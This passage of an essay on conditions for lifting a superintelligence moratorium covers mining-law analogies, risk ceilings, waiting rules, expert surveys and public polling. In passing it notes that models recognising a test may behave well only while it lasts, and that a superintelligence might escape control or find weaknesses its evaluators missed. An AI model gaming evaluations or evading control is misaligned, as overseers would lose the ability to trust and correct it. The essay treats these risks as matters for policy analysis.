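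The act also did not specify whether a single mine had to pass both tests. The Wisconsin DNR's *Status report on the review of the Crandon Mine* (1999) called the law "silent" on this and concluded that two separate mines could satisfy the tests. Citizens and some legislators petitioned for rules that would require one mine, in an environment like Wisconsin's, to pass both. The state's Natural Resources Board unanimously refused in December 1999, on the DNR's advice that such rules would contradict the act. The Sierra Club maintains that the legislature clearly intended a single mine to pass both tests.

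In January 1999, Nicolet Minerals, the developer of the proposed Crandon mine in northern Wisconsin, submitted three example mines under the law. It offered the McLaughlin gold mine in California, which had opened in 1983, to meet the operating test; the Cullaton Lake gold mine in northern Canada, which had closed in 1985, to meet the closure test; and the Sacaton copper mine in Arizona, which had run from 1972 to 1984, to meet both.

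In May 2002 the department ruled that Sacaton did not yet qualify. It had no reason to think the mine had polluted anything, but there was "simply not enough information from which to draw any conclusion" about the years after closure. Opponents of the Crandon mine had a more basic objection to using a mine in an Arizona desert as evidence about a Wisconsin wetland. Mines and Communities' *Final End to Crandon Mine Controversy in Wisconsin?* celebrated the ruling as a rejection of that comparison. The objection has some force, since acid drainage depends on water, but the legislature had chosen not to make it part of the test.

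A judge was to decide at the end of the permit process whether Crandon met the law as a whole, but nobody ever ruled on it. In October 2003 the Forest County Potawatomi and the Sokaogon Chippewa bought the site and announced that they would withdraw the applications, according to The Daily Cardinal's *New Crandon site owners have no plans to mine property* (2003). They paid $16.5 million from their gaming revenues (*Wis. tribes buying out mine interest for $16.5M*, 2003). The department never found that any applicant had met the conditions, according to Infosuperior's *Wisconsin Sulfide Mining Ban Eliminated*.

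Legislators who wanted to repeal the law pointed to the Flambeau mine in Wisconsin as a clean example. But according to LexBlog, the mine operated from about 1993 to 1997, so it could not have passed a ten-year operating test. Monitoring after it closed also showed elevated copper, and WILL (2021), a paper supporting repeal, quotes the Sierra Club's reply that a federal judge had found violations of the Clean Water Act on eleven counts. An appeals court reversed that judgment in 2013 because the state had told the company that its mining permit covered the discharges. The reversal would have helped Flambeau under the 1998 definition of pollution, though it did not change the amount of copper in the water.

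The Wisconsin Legislature's *2017 Wisconsin Act 134* repealed the two tests, effective July 2018 according to the Wisconsin Legislative Council's *Nonferrous Metallic Mining*. The votes were much closer this time, 19 to 14 and 53 to 38. The department must now find that a mine's technology is "capable" of complying with environmental rules, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Governor Walker Signs “Mining for America” Bill into Law in Rhinelander*. This finding relies on engineers' forecasts rather than a record of past results.

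Clean Wisconsin's *Passed Mining Moratorium Act* credits the 1998 law with essentially ending many types of metal mining in the state. The law may have had that effect, but the evidence is thin because the only developer that submitted examples sold its stake before a ruling. Repealing the law did not quickly lead to many new mines. *Mining company close to securing a prospecting permit to drill* (Kaeding, 2026) reports that in November 2026 one company was still waiting for a permit to drill 25 more exploratory holes in a national forest. Metal prices, geology and local opposition probably matter too.

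A track record is hard to require for superintelligence because someone has to take the risk of building it first. Wisconsin could wait for results from Arizona and Canada, where a spill would not have reached its lakes. Under a worldwide prohibition, no country would be producing such results, and if one built a superintelligence that escaped control, the damage might spread to others. Developers could offer the record of weaker AI systems, but they would have to show that those systems are similar enough, a question Wisconsin's legislators dropped from their bill. Good test results are also weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use, because models that recognise a test may behave well only while it lasts.

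### A ceiling on the risk

Another approach is to accept some risk and specify how much. Mowshowitz would wait until the risk of everyone dying is "very low", though not zero. A law would need a number. In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living near a plant already face.

Engineers can estimate the risk from a nuclear reactor because they know how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has failure rates for superintelligence, so an estimate would rest on the judgement of experts who disagree widely. Setting a limit on the risk is also partly a value judgement about how much danger people should accept and in return for what.

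A ceiling must also specify what it covers. If ten companies each build a system with an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is nearly 10%. Lifting a moratorium frees everyone to build, so a ceiling on each system would permit far more risk than it appears to. A ceiling on the whole activity would avoid this, but someone would have to predict how many companies will build and how careful the worst of them will be.

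Even a well-drafted ceiling leaves out what people gain or lose by waiting. The moratorium continues if the risk is just above the limit and nobody expects research to reduce it further, and it ends if the risk is just below the limit, even when the risk is falling so fast that another year would make the technology much safer.

### When waiting stops paying

A waiting rule compares the next period of research with the cost of delay. It ends the moratorium if

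*risk removed by one more period × loss from a catastrophe ≤ cost of one more period of delay*

provided that the benefits of the technology exceed the expected loss that remains. Without the proviso, the rule would release a very dangerous technology as soon as research on it stalled.

Suppose that a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm and that each year of delay does 3. The risk of catastrophe is now 2%, and a year of research would cut it to 1.5%. That would reduce expected harm by 5 units, more than the delay would add, so waiting is better. Research then slows, and the following year would cut the risk by only 0.2 percentage points, or 2 units of expected harm, which is less than the delay would add.

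| Risk at the start of the year | Fall expected from a year's research | Value of waiting | Cost of waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5 points | 5 | 3 | Wait |
| 1.5% | 0.2 points | 2 | 3 | Lift, if the benefits exceed 15 |

A fixed ceiling of 1% would keep the moratorium going for three more years, since the risk falls by 0.2 points a year and would take that long to drop below the ceiling. Waiting would sacrifice 9 units to avoid an expected loss of 6. A ceiling of 2%, by contrast, would allow the moratorium to end at the start, although another year of research is clearly worth having.

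The rule as stated covers only the next period, which is a mistake if progress comes in bursts. If the next year would remove 0.2 points but the year after would remove a full point, waiting for both would lose 6 units and save 12. Whoever applies the rule should also check whether any longer wait would save more than it loses. This requires a forecast of research progress, and people who want to lift the moratorium have an incentive to make that forecast pessimistic.

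The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) applies the same kind of reasoning to AI. It compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

Bostrom first considers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a successful launch kept everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching would raise life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the risk that it kills everyone at once, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, giving people 60 years left on average, the limit would be 33%.

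Waiting may be even better than launching at the 97% level, so that figure is not a recommendation to launch. In Bostrom's second model, safety research lowers the risk over time, while people keep dying of ordinary causes. If people have 40 years left to live on average, about 2.5% of them die in each year of delay. If a launch has an 80% chance of success, each year of delay therefore reduces people's average chance of a very long life by about two percentage points. Another year of waiting is worthwhile only if research lowers the risk by more than that.

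Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. On Bostrom's assumptions about lifespans, and with a starting risk of 20%, people should launch at once if research removes only 1% of the remaining risk each year, because waiting barely makes the launch safer. If research halves the risk every year, the best delay is about two and a half years. If it halves the risk every month, six months are enough.

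These answers depend heavily on whose losses count. Bostrom counts only people alive now. If the future generations that extinction would prevent also count, the loss is far larger. In the example above, raising the loss from 1,000 to 1,000,000 while keeping the harm from delay at 3 would make even a 0.2-point fall in risk worth 2,000. The moratorium would then continue until a year of research reduced the risk by less than 0.0003 points. Bostrom's earlier work showed that very long delays can be best when future generations count, and he warns that the 2026 paper leaves out important factors. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

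When the moratorium ends also depends on who applies the rule. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier calculation, found that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity, but that selfish actors should be willing to accept larger risks. An ageing executive who cares mainly about personal survival might apply the waiting rule honestly and still end the moratorium much sooner than the public would.

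The rule also needs adjusting for mistakes that nobody can undo. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness when doing so would be permanent and better information might arrive later. They showed that even someone indifferent to risk should be more reluctant to develop than a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits suggests, because waiting preserves the chance to act on new information.

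Suppose a technology has an even chance of bringing a benefit of 30 or a loss of 20. Its expected value is 5, so building it now looks worthwhile. But suppose a year's delay for research would mean a loss of 3 and reveal which outcome to expect. People could then build only if the news was good, so the expected value of waiting is half of 30, minus 3, or 12. The research is valuable because it can stop people from building something harmful, even though it does not make the technology any safer. An official who counted only improvements in safety would overlook that value.

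Waiting would be much less valuable if people could easily shut the technology down after building it, because they could then learn by trying it. Building superintelligence may well be irreversible. But delay also does irreversible harm, because people die while waiting for a cure. Arrow and Fisher's argument therefore supports waiting only while people can still learn something that could change the decision.

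### Can research continue during the moratorium?

A moratorium might prevent this learning, and Dean Ball objected on those grounds to a prohibition that lasts "until proven safe". His objection surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement. Kokotajlo had assumed that the drafters added the condition as a concession to people like Ball, who would otherwise see the proposal as a permanent ban.

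This objection is serious because if a moratorium stops all the research that could reduce the risk or reveal its size, another year of it gains nothing. Under the waiting rule, such a moratorium should be lifted at once as pointless if the expected benefits exceed the expected loss, and otherwise kept permanently as a de facto ban. In Bostrom's model, too, the best choice is never to launch if the risk is extreme and safety never improves.

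One reply is to exempt the research. California's law lets companies and officials do everything short of granting a certificate and building a plant. An exemption for AI could cover work on smaller models, methods for inspecting how a model reaches its decisions, and ways to confine a dangerous model. Mowshowitz already reads the 2025 statement as prohibiting only work with a substantial chance of directly producing a superintelligence. Another participant in the exchange told Ball that societies already ban technologies they consider unsafe without creating an all-powerful authority, and that developers can show that a technology is safe before they build it.

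Whether an exemption is enough depends on how much researchers can learn about a superintelligence from smaller systems. If methods for controlling today's models also work on a superintelligence, researchers can make most of the progress under the moratorium. If the dangerous behavior appears only in far more capable systems, the exempt research will miss it, much as studying a dry mine in Arizona might reveal little about a wet one in Wisconsin. Officials would then have to let someone build a more dangerous system to study it, and Ball's worry about giving that power to a single approved group would apply again.

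A second reply is to stop asking for proof. Mowshowitz argues that people should reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most technologies, because never building superintelligence would have major downsides too. This removes an impossible demand and fits the 2025 statement, which does not mention proof. Regulators would need less evidence, but they would still have to estimate the risk. If the moratorium blocks the relevant experiments, they cannot tell whether the risk is 1% or 30%, so this reply depends on the first.

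Bostrom proposes a later pause. For many of the values he tries, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers can study the actual system. That would answer Ball's objection better than any exemption for smaller models. But people would have to build what the 2025 statement would forbid, keep it from escaping or being stolen, and keep its owners from using it early. The pause would also come too late for anyone who thinks that a superintelligence would be dangerous as soon as it existed. Bostrom himself warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

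## Expert agreement and how to measure it

Outside mathematics, every standard of safety depends at some point on the judgement of experts, and the 2025 statement explicitly requires that judgement. A scientific consensus is agreement among a defined group of experts on a defined proposition, above a stated level. Its value as evidence depends on how independently the experts reached their views, because a thousand people who all trusted the same mistaken paper would agree as firmly as a thousand who had each checked the claim. For superintelligence, changing the group, the proposition, the level of agreement or the experts' independence can change whether a consensus exists or how much it counts as evidence.

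### The four parts of a consensus

The wording of a proposition can determine whether most experts agree with it, even if everything else stays fixed. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, using several wordings to ask how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something comparably bad. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of them, depending on the wording, gave a chance of at least 10%. The share who put the risk below 10% therefore ranged from 62.2%, a clear majority, to 48.6%, slightly less than half.

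The 2025 statement's proposition that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably" is harder to poll. One researcher might picture a careful government laboratory in 2050 and another a commercial race next year, so they could give opposite answers while agreeing on every technical point. A usable question would have to specify who builds the system, under what rules, and what counts as losing control of it.

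Professional forecasters have also confused the share of experts who choose an answer with the probability that the answer is right. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, runs a standing panel of AI experts called LEAP. In 2025 the institute asked panel members what share of the panel would later judge AI progress up to 2030 to have been "rapid", and reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. But someone who is sure that progress will be moderate could still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. After readers pointed out the mistake, the institute corrected its report and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

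The choice of experts can matter more than the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard University, the audience's median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40% and 60%. In 2023, AI researchers' median answer to a very similar question was 5%. The audience had chosen to attend, and AI had advanced a good deal since 2023.

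Milder selection affects any group of AI experts. People who fear superintelligence are more likely to become safety researchers, and people who look forward to it are more likely to join a company building it. A moratorium that depended on a poll would probably continue if safety researchers were polled, but might end if company staff were. Excluding everyone with a financial stake, as Tegmark would for his reviewers, also excludes many of the people who know the most advanced systems best.

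The level of agreement required to end a moratorium determines how many dissenters are needed to keep it in force. If 95% of experts must agree that it can safely end, 101 people in a field of 2,000 can prolong it. If a simple majority is enough, the moratorium could end while 49% of the field expects a catastrophe.

Independence is the hardest part to observe. Experts who read the same papers, run the same tests and talk to each other tend to be wrong together. If the errors of *n* experts are equally large on average and any two of them have correlation *ρ*, the experts' average judgement is as accurate as that of

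*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent experts. For 100 experts whose judgements correlate at 0.2, this is 100 / 20.8, or about five. Asking more of them barely helps, because the formula never exceeds 1/*ρ*, so a million such experts would still carry the information of five. Nobody knows the true correlation among AI researchers on this subject, but 0.2 does not seem high for people who trained on the same textbooks. A pollster would gain more from a few people with a different background, in computer security for instance, than from another thousand machine learning researchers.

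### Surveys and the people who do not answer

The most direct way to measure agreement is to list the experts, ask them all a question and count the replies. The main difficulty is that most of them don't reply. Suppose 1,000 experts receive a survey, 200 answer and 160 of those (80%) agree with the proposition. True agreement could be anywhere from 16%, if the other 800 all disagree, to 96%, if they all agree. The usual margin of error for 200 answers is about six percentage points, but it applies only if the 800 hold similar views to those who answered.

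In 2023 AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues to take a survey, and about 15% took part. The median respondent put the risk of extinction or something similar at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, so at least half the respondents put it at 5% or more. The share of all invited researchers who would put it that high could be anywhere from about 7.5% to 92.5%, depending on how those who didn't take part would have answered.

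The true figure is very unlikely to be near either end. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, gives several reasons in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so people could not easily decide whether to take part based on their views about extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the population.

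The most convincing check is that researchers who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%, so a higher response rate among worried researchers cannot explain the result. However, they answered when GPT-4 was new, and ending a moratorium today would require more recent answers.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had special access to the future and hides how varied and uncertain their views are. They instead asked researchers who had published AI papers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs.

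This is a fair warning against reading too much into a median, but the two surveys are compatible. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. A list of top worries would also be of very little use to a government deciding whether to lift a moratorium, because the share of experts who fear a technology above everything else, whether 3% or 90%, doesn't establish whether it is safe to build.

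The two teams also disagree about the second survey's response rate, which O’Donovan and colleagues report as 7.6% and AI Impacts as 4%. The team emailed 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 (7.6%) started the questionnaire, but only 4,260 sets of answers (4.3%) entered the analysis. If a law made the end of a moratorium depend on a survey with a minimum response rate, it would have to define how to calculate that rate. The team also collected its answers in mid-2024 but published this analysis in March 2026, a long delay for opinions about AI.

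### Panels and Delphi rounds

A standing panel can track changes in opinion because its organisers question the same people repeatedly. The LEAP panel includes a broad range of experts, as well as superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting events. Only 63 of the 277 experts who answered in one 2025 round were computer scientists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). The others were economists, people working in industry and researchers at think tanks.

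The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts, made in May and June 2026, for a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. The 10% figure is more relevant because in the rapid scenario AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, which is closer to what the 2025 statement would prohibit.

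LEAP also collects forecasts that can soon be checked. In a round that opened on April 20, 2026, experts predicted how long a software task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Task length is measured by the time a human expert needs. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on May 8, before the round had closed, the evaluation group METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the progress that experts expected over eight months had appeared in under three weeks. One bad forecast is a reason to be careful with the same experts' estimates for 2100, though not to dismiss the panel.

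The Delphi method lets experts learn from each other. They answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers if they wish. The organisers repeat this for several rounds. Because nobody knows who wrote which answer, the experts can't defer to a famous colleague.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran three such rounds in late 2025 with 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to things like democracy. On average, the experts gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing such a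 catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. With cost-effective precautions, the figure was 12%.

For some other questions, such as who is responsible for dealing with each risk, the team defined consensus as at least 90% of answers falling within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% falling exactly on it. The experts met this standard on many of those questions, and mostly agreed that the developers of general-purpose AI bear high responsibility. The team did not apply a threshold to the estimates of harm. After three rounds, the experts were still sharply divided over how likely the catastrophic outcomes were, and the decision to end a moratorium would depend on that likelihood.

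Some of the experts had nominated themselves, and they rated only risks in their own specialities, which may have raised the estimates. Delphi rounds also reduce independence, since by the last round everyone has read everyone else's answers. The experts' agreement is stronger evidence than before if they changed their answers because they learned something, but weaker if they did so to fit in. The final scores look the same in both cases, but the organisers can partly tell the difference by keeping the first answers and asking people why they changed them.

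| Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (AI Impacts) | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median 5% or 10%, by wording |
| Risk specialists, late 2025 (Saeri and colleagues) | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm within five years, from dangerous capabilities | Mean 21.5% |
| Mixed expert panel, mid-2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | Median 2% or 10%, by speed of progress |

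These figures don't show whether experts have grown more or less worried, because the groups were asked about different outcomes. A million deaths is about 0.01% of humanity, and a large enough financial crash would meet the specialists' definition without killing anyone. None of the three groups answered the question in the 2025 statement.

### Weighting experts by their record

These surveys and panels count every expert equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method in the 1980s that gives more weight to experts who can show that they judge uncertainty well. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, describe how it works:

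1. Analysts write calibration questions, usually ten or more, from the experts' own field. The experts do not know the answers, but the analysts do or soon will.
2. Each expert answers with a range, typically one that should contain the true value 90% of the time, and a best guess.
3. The analysts score each expert's statistical accuracy. An expert whose ranges are honest will miss four or more of ten questions only about 1% of the time, so anyone who does gets a very low score.
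4. A second score rewards narrow ranges, because otherwise an expert could do well by giving absurdly wide ones.
5. The analysts multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight. Experts below a cut-off for accuracy get no weight at all, though their answers stay on record.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, examined 49 studies on subjects from volcanoes to food prices after Brexit. Only 133 of the 516 experts passed a conventional test of statistical accuracy, though most panels had at least one who did. To see whether weighting experts by their performance helps, the researchers set the weights using some of the calibration questions and tested the weighted panels on the rest. These panels scored better than equally weighted ones in 42 of the 49 studies.

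The advantage came from narrower ranges. On statistical accuracy alone, equal weighting did somewhat better, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43. Cooke was also testing his own method, and he used calibration questions because the answers to the questions that mattered seldom arrive in time. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method fairly demanding to carry out.

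Analysts could easily find calibration questions about AI, such as what the next model will score on a test or how long a task it will complete. But an expert who predicts test scores well may have no special insight into whether people can control a system much smarter than themselves. Volcanologists usually answer calibration questions about volcanoes, whereas nobody can test AI experts on past superintelligences because there haven't been any. The method would still identify experts who are far too sure of themselves, and they may be the most dangerous people to rely on when deciding whether to end a moratorium.

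### An average can hide a majority, or a minority

Suppose 90% of experts put the risk of catastrophe at 1%, and the other 10% put it at 20%. The average is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%.

If nine experts in ten give an estimate of 1%, the remaining estimates can still raise the mean to nearly 3%. The median would then meet a legal ceiling of 2%, but the mean would not. Real surveys have similar gaps, and one question in the 2023 survey had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

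Analysts can also combine the estimates in ways that reduce the influence of the minority. The geometric mean in this example is about 1.3%, and the harmonic mean is 1.1%. In a starker example from Colson and Cooke, one expert says 1% and another says 99%. The ordinary average is 50%, the geometric mean is about 10% and the harmonic mean is about 2%. Bamber and colleagues, whose analysis Colson and Cooke reproduce, showed that the common shortcut of averaging the ends of experts' ranges is mathematically equivalent to harmonic weighting. They also found that this shortcut produced such overconfident results that it failed the accuracy test in 18 of 33 studies.

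Weighting experts by past performance could raise or lower the combined estimate. If the worried minority had the better record and received half the weight, the estimate would be 10.5%. If they all fell below the cut-off, it would be 1%.

The ordinary average is probably the best single summary of experts' estimates of the risk of a catastrophe. Someone who cannot tell which group is right, and gives each expert an equal chance of being right, should expect a risk of 2.9%. The median would be the same even if the minority put the risk at 90%. But a few extreme answers can dominate the average. If one expert in a hundred says that doom is certain, that answer alone adds a percentage point. Officials should therefore look at the spread of answers and read the minority's reasons before they compare any single figure with a ceiling.

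### Agreement is not the same as evidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, rates evidence and agreement separately. It describes the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. It then combines the two into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. When it has enough information, it also states a probability in fixed terms, such as "very likely" for at least 90%.

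The authors review the published research, respond to thousands of comments and argue until they have a wording they can accept, without taking a poll. Governments then approve the summary line by line, which makes the result hard for them to disown but also gives them a chance to soften it.

The 2025 statement requires consensus but, unlike the IPCC's scale, sets no standard for evidence. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence to study, so experts could agree strongly that it is controllable when the evidence is thin. The IPCC would normally withhold high confidence from such a finding, but an agreement based on theory and on tests of weaker systems might satisfy the 2025 statement. A better condition would also specify the evidence that the experts must have seen.

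### The 95% standard

In *What is future-proof science?*, the philosopher of science Peter Vickers (2022) advises outsiders to judge a scientific claim by expert agreement rather than weigh the evidence themselves. They should ask whether at least 95% of the relevant scientists would call the claim a "scientific fact", and whether those scientists form a large, international and diverse community. Vickers argues that nobody has ever overturned a claim that passed this test.

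Vickers's favourite example is continental drift, which began as speculation and became a consensus. Instruments later measured the continents moving, as he recounts in Durham University's *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*. The earlier opinion against drift would have failed the requirement of diversity. Critics might point out that geologists in several countries were just as united in calling the idea hopeless, but geologists in other countries, such as South Africa, were more open to it. The record is impressive, but nobody polled scientists in past centuries, so historians have to estimate how many agreed. They already know which claims survived, and this may bias their estimates.

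Vickers has since tried to measure agreement directly. For *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (2024), Vickers, Adamo and colleagues recruited a local representative at each of 30 institutions in 12 countries. The representatives emailed scientists at their own institution a link to a single statement, that science has put it "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19. Scientists responded on a five-point scale, which takes about ten seconds. In June 2023 the survey reached 20,085 scientists, and 33.9% replied, a high rate for this kind of survey.

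Only 93.2% agreed that a virus causes the disease, short of the 95% mark, even though this is one of the most secure facts in recent medicine. Much of the shortfall seems to have come from the wording. At Argentina's national research council, agreement was 78%. When the team surveyed scientists there again, using a statement that scientific evidence "shows us" that a virus causes the disease, agreement rose above 99%. Some respondents may hold that science never puts anything beyond doubt, and others may enjoy being contrary. Coda Story reports that an early pilot about the colour of grass produced nearly worthless data, because scientists started arguing about whether colour is a property of objects at all.

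Agreement also fell during the survey, from 95.2% at the halfway point to 93.2% at the end, after a reminder went out. Late respondents were therefore more sceptical, and people who never responded might be more sceptical still.

Vickers and colleagues therefore sensibly suggest treating about 93% agreement as a solid consensus under their method, and comparing later results with that figure. A legislature could similarly require agreement about superintelligence to come close to agreement on an uncontroversial fact, with the same scientists answering both questions in the same week. If it instead wrote a flat 95% into the moratorium, a few awkward respondents could keep the moratorium going forever.

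The network has grown since then, and more than 80 institutions have provisionally agreed to take part in the current phase, according to C-SCOPE's *The Centre for Scientific Community Opinion Polling and Evaluation*. It could be a quick and cheap way to poll academics about AI. But the 2023 survey covered physics, chemistry, biology, earth sciences and health sciences, and it left out scientists in industry, who are hard to identify and contact. A poll on superintelligence would need to add computer scientists and find a way to reach company researchers.

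The bigger problem is that Vickers's standard is for established facts, and "it will be done safely" is a prediction. Careful scientists would hesitate to call any prediction about an unbuilt machine a fact, however confident they were, so applying the 95% standard literally would probably make the 2025 proposal a de facto ban. Replacing "fact" with something like "likely" would loosen the standard, but the historical record that makes it attractive would no longer apply.

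### Two expert beliefs that fell in 2026

Two recent cases in computer science test how far to trust experts who agree. One is HAWK, a digital signature scheme that its designers hoped would resist quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of review by cryptographers. In July 2026 Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The designers withdrew HAWK the day after the announcement, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

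Halving the strength of a key from 128 bits to 64 can make an infeasible attack feasible. No one can break a scheme if doing so takes about 2^128 steps, but a large organisation could carry out an attack that needs only 2^64.

3-SAT is a logic problem in which one looks for a way to satisfy a long list of simple conditions at once. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed to solve its hardest cases grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Computer scientists had relied on the hypothesis for about 25 years to argue that many other problems are hard too. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted it with a machine-checked proof. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Results that depended on the hypothesis have lost that support.

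Neither case is a counterexample to Vickers. Cryptographers were still reviewing HAWK because they had not decided whether to trust it. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a working assumption, and some prominent researchers openly doubted its stronger version. A pollster who asked whether the hypothesis was an established fact would probably have found far less than 95% agreement.

But the evidence for both beliefs was that many clever people had looked for an attack or a faster method and had not found one. How much this proves depends on how varied the searches were. These people had learned much the same techniques, so their failures were correlated, and a new kind of searcher succeeded quickly. The simpler proofs that followed suggest that people could have found the answer.

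Agreement that a superintelligence is controllable might well rest on similar evidence. Experts would try to make the system misbehave or escape and, when they failed, conclude that it was safe. If the system is much better than they are at finding weaknesses, it could find one they missed.

### Is there anything better than fallible agreement?

Experts can be wrong together, but a government that ignores them still has to rely on somebody. Grace argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that policy decisions are already bets on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unspoken guesses of whoever is in charge. This seems right as a point about evidence, which is separate from whether experts have the authority to decide. A single expert is a poor substitute for a group, since only about a quarter of the experts in Cooke's studies passed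 the accuracy test, and a company that wants to sell the technology is probably a worse one.

The review of HAWK was also useful, even though it ended with an attack. Cryptographers had broken several rival schemes within weeks of publication, so a scheme that had survived for two years was more likely to be secure than one that nobody had examined. The review process worked as intended, because the attack appeared while HAWK was still a candidate and before anyone had deployed it.

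That defence depends on finding the mistake before it can do harm. Designers can withdraw a signature scheme, and mathematicians can give up a hypothesis, but people might not be able to withdraw a superintelligence. Expert agreement may therefore be the best evidence available and still be too weak on its own to justify lifting a moratorium. It would be stronger evidence if the experts had been paid to find flaws, came from rival schools of thought, and had attacked their own conclusions with the strongest available AI systems, which have just found what years of human review missed.

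Expert disagreement is easier to act on than agreement. If 30% of well-informed experts expect a catastrophe, they presumably have reasons that others can examine, whereas near-unanimity may only mean that everyone has the same blind spot. A survey can therefore provide better evidence for continuing a moratorium than for ending one. People who want to lift the moratorium will object that some experts always dissent, and they are right about the last few percent. In Vickers's survey, almost 7% of the scientists did not agree that a virus causes COVID-19.

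## Public support and how to measure it

The 2025 statement would keep its prohibition in place until there is "strong public buy-in" as well as a scientific consensus. Buy-in could mean at least four things. The weakest is acquiescence, where people put up with a technology whatever they think of it. Majority approval means more than half would say yes if asked. Informed approval means more than half would still say yes after hearing the evidence and the arguments on both sides. The strongest is broad societal consensus, a phrase from the debate about genetically edited children. It requires a decision that groups who usually disagree can all accept.

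Many Americans already go along with AI without approving of it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) reported that Americans were using AI more while thinking less of it. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey that month found that 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade and 42% a negative one. If using a product counted as buy-in, AI companies could say they already had it, and requiring strong buy-in would add nothing. "Strong" also suggests more than 51% in one poll, but it could still mean anything from a solid majority to something close to general agreement.

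### The poll published with the statement

The Future of Life Institute released a poll alongside the statement. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025 (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". It gave examples and mentioned that proponents expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks.

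The firm classed 64% of adults as "not bought in" because they thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or that developers should first confirm they can control it and make it safe. It classed 16% as "bought in" because they wanted development to go ahead through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and another 16% as "ambiguous".

The 64% combines two groups who would react very differently to the end of a prohibition. Thirty percent of adults said superintelligence should never be developed, and about 34% would wait for safety. The institute's press release, by Hardin, described the whole 64% as wanting development to wait for scientific agreement. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) is more careful and mentions the people who said never. If everyone stuck to their answers,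 approval could not rise above 70% even after every scientist agreed that superintelligence was safe. A law that defined strong buy-in as three-quarters of the public would then be a ban in practice.

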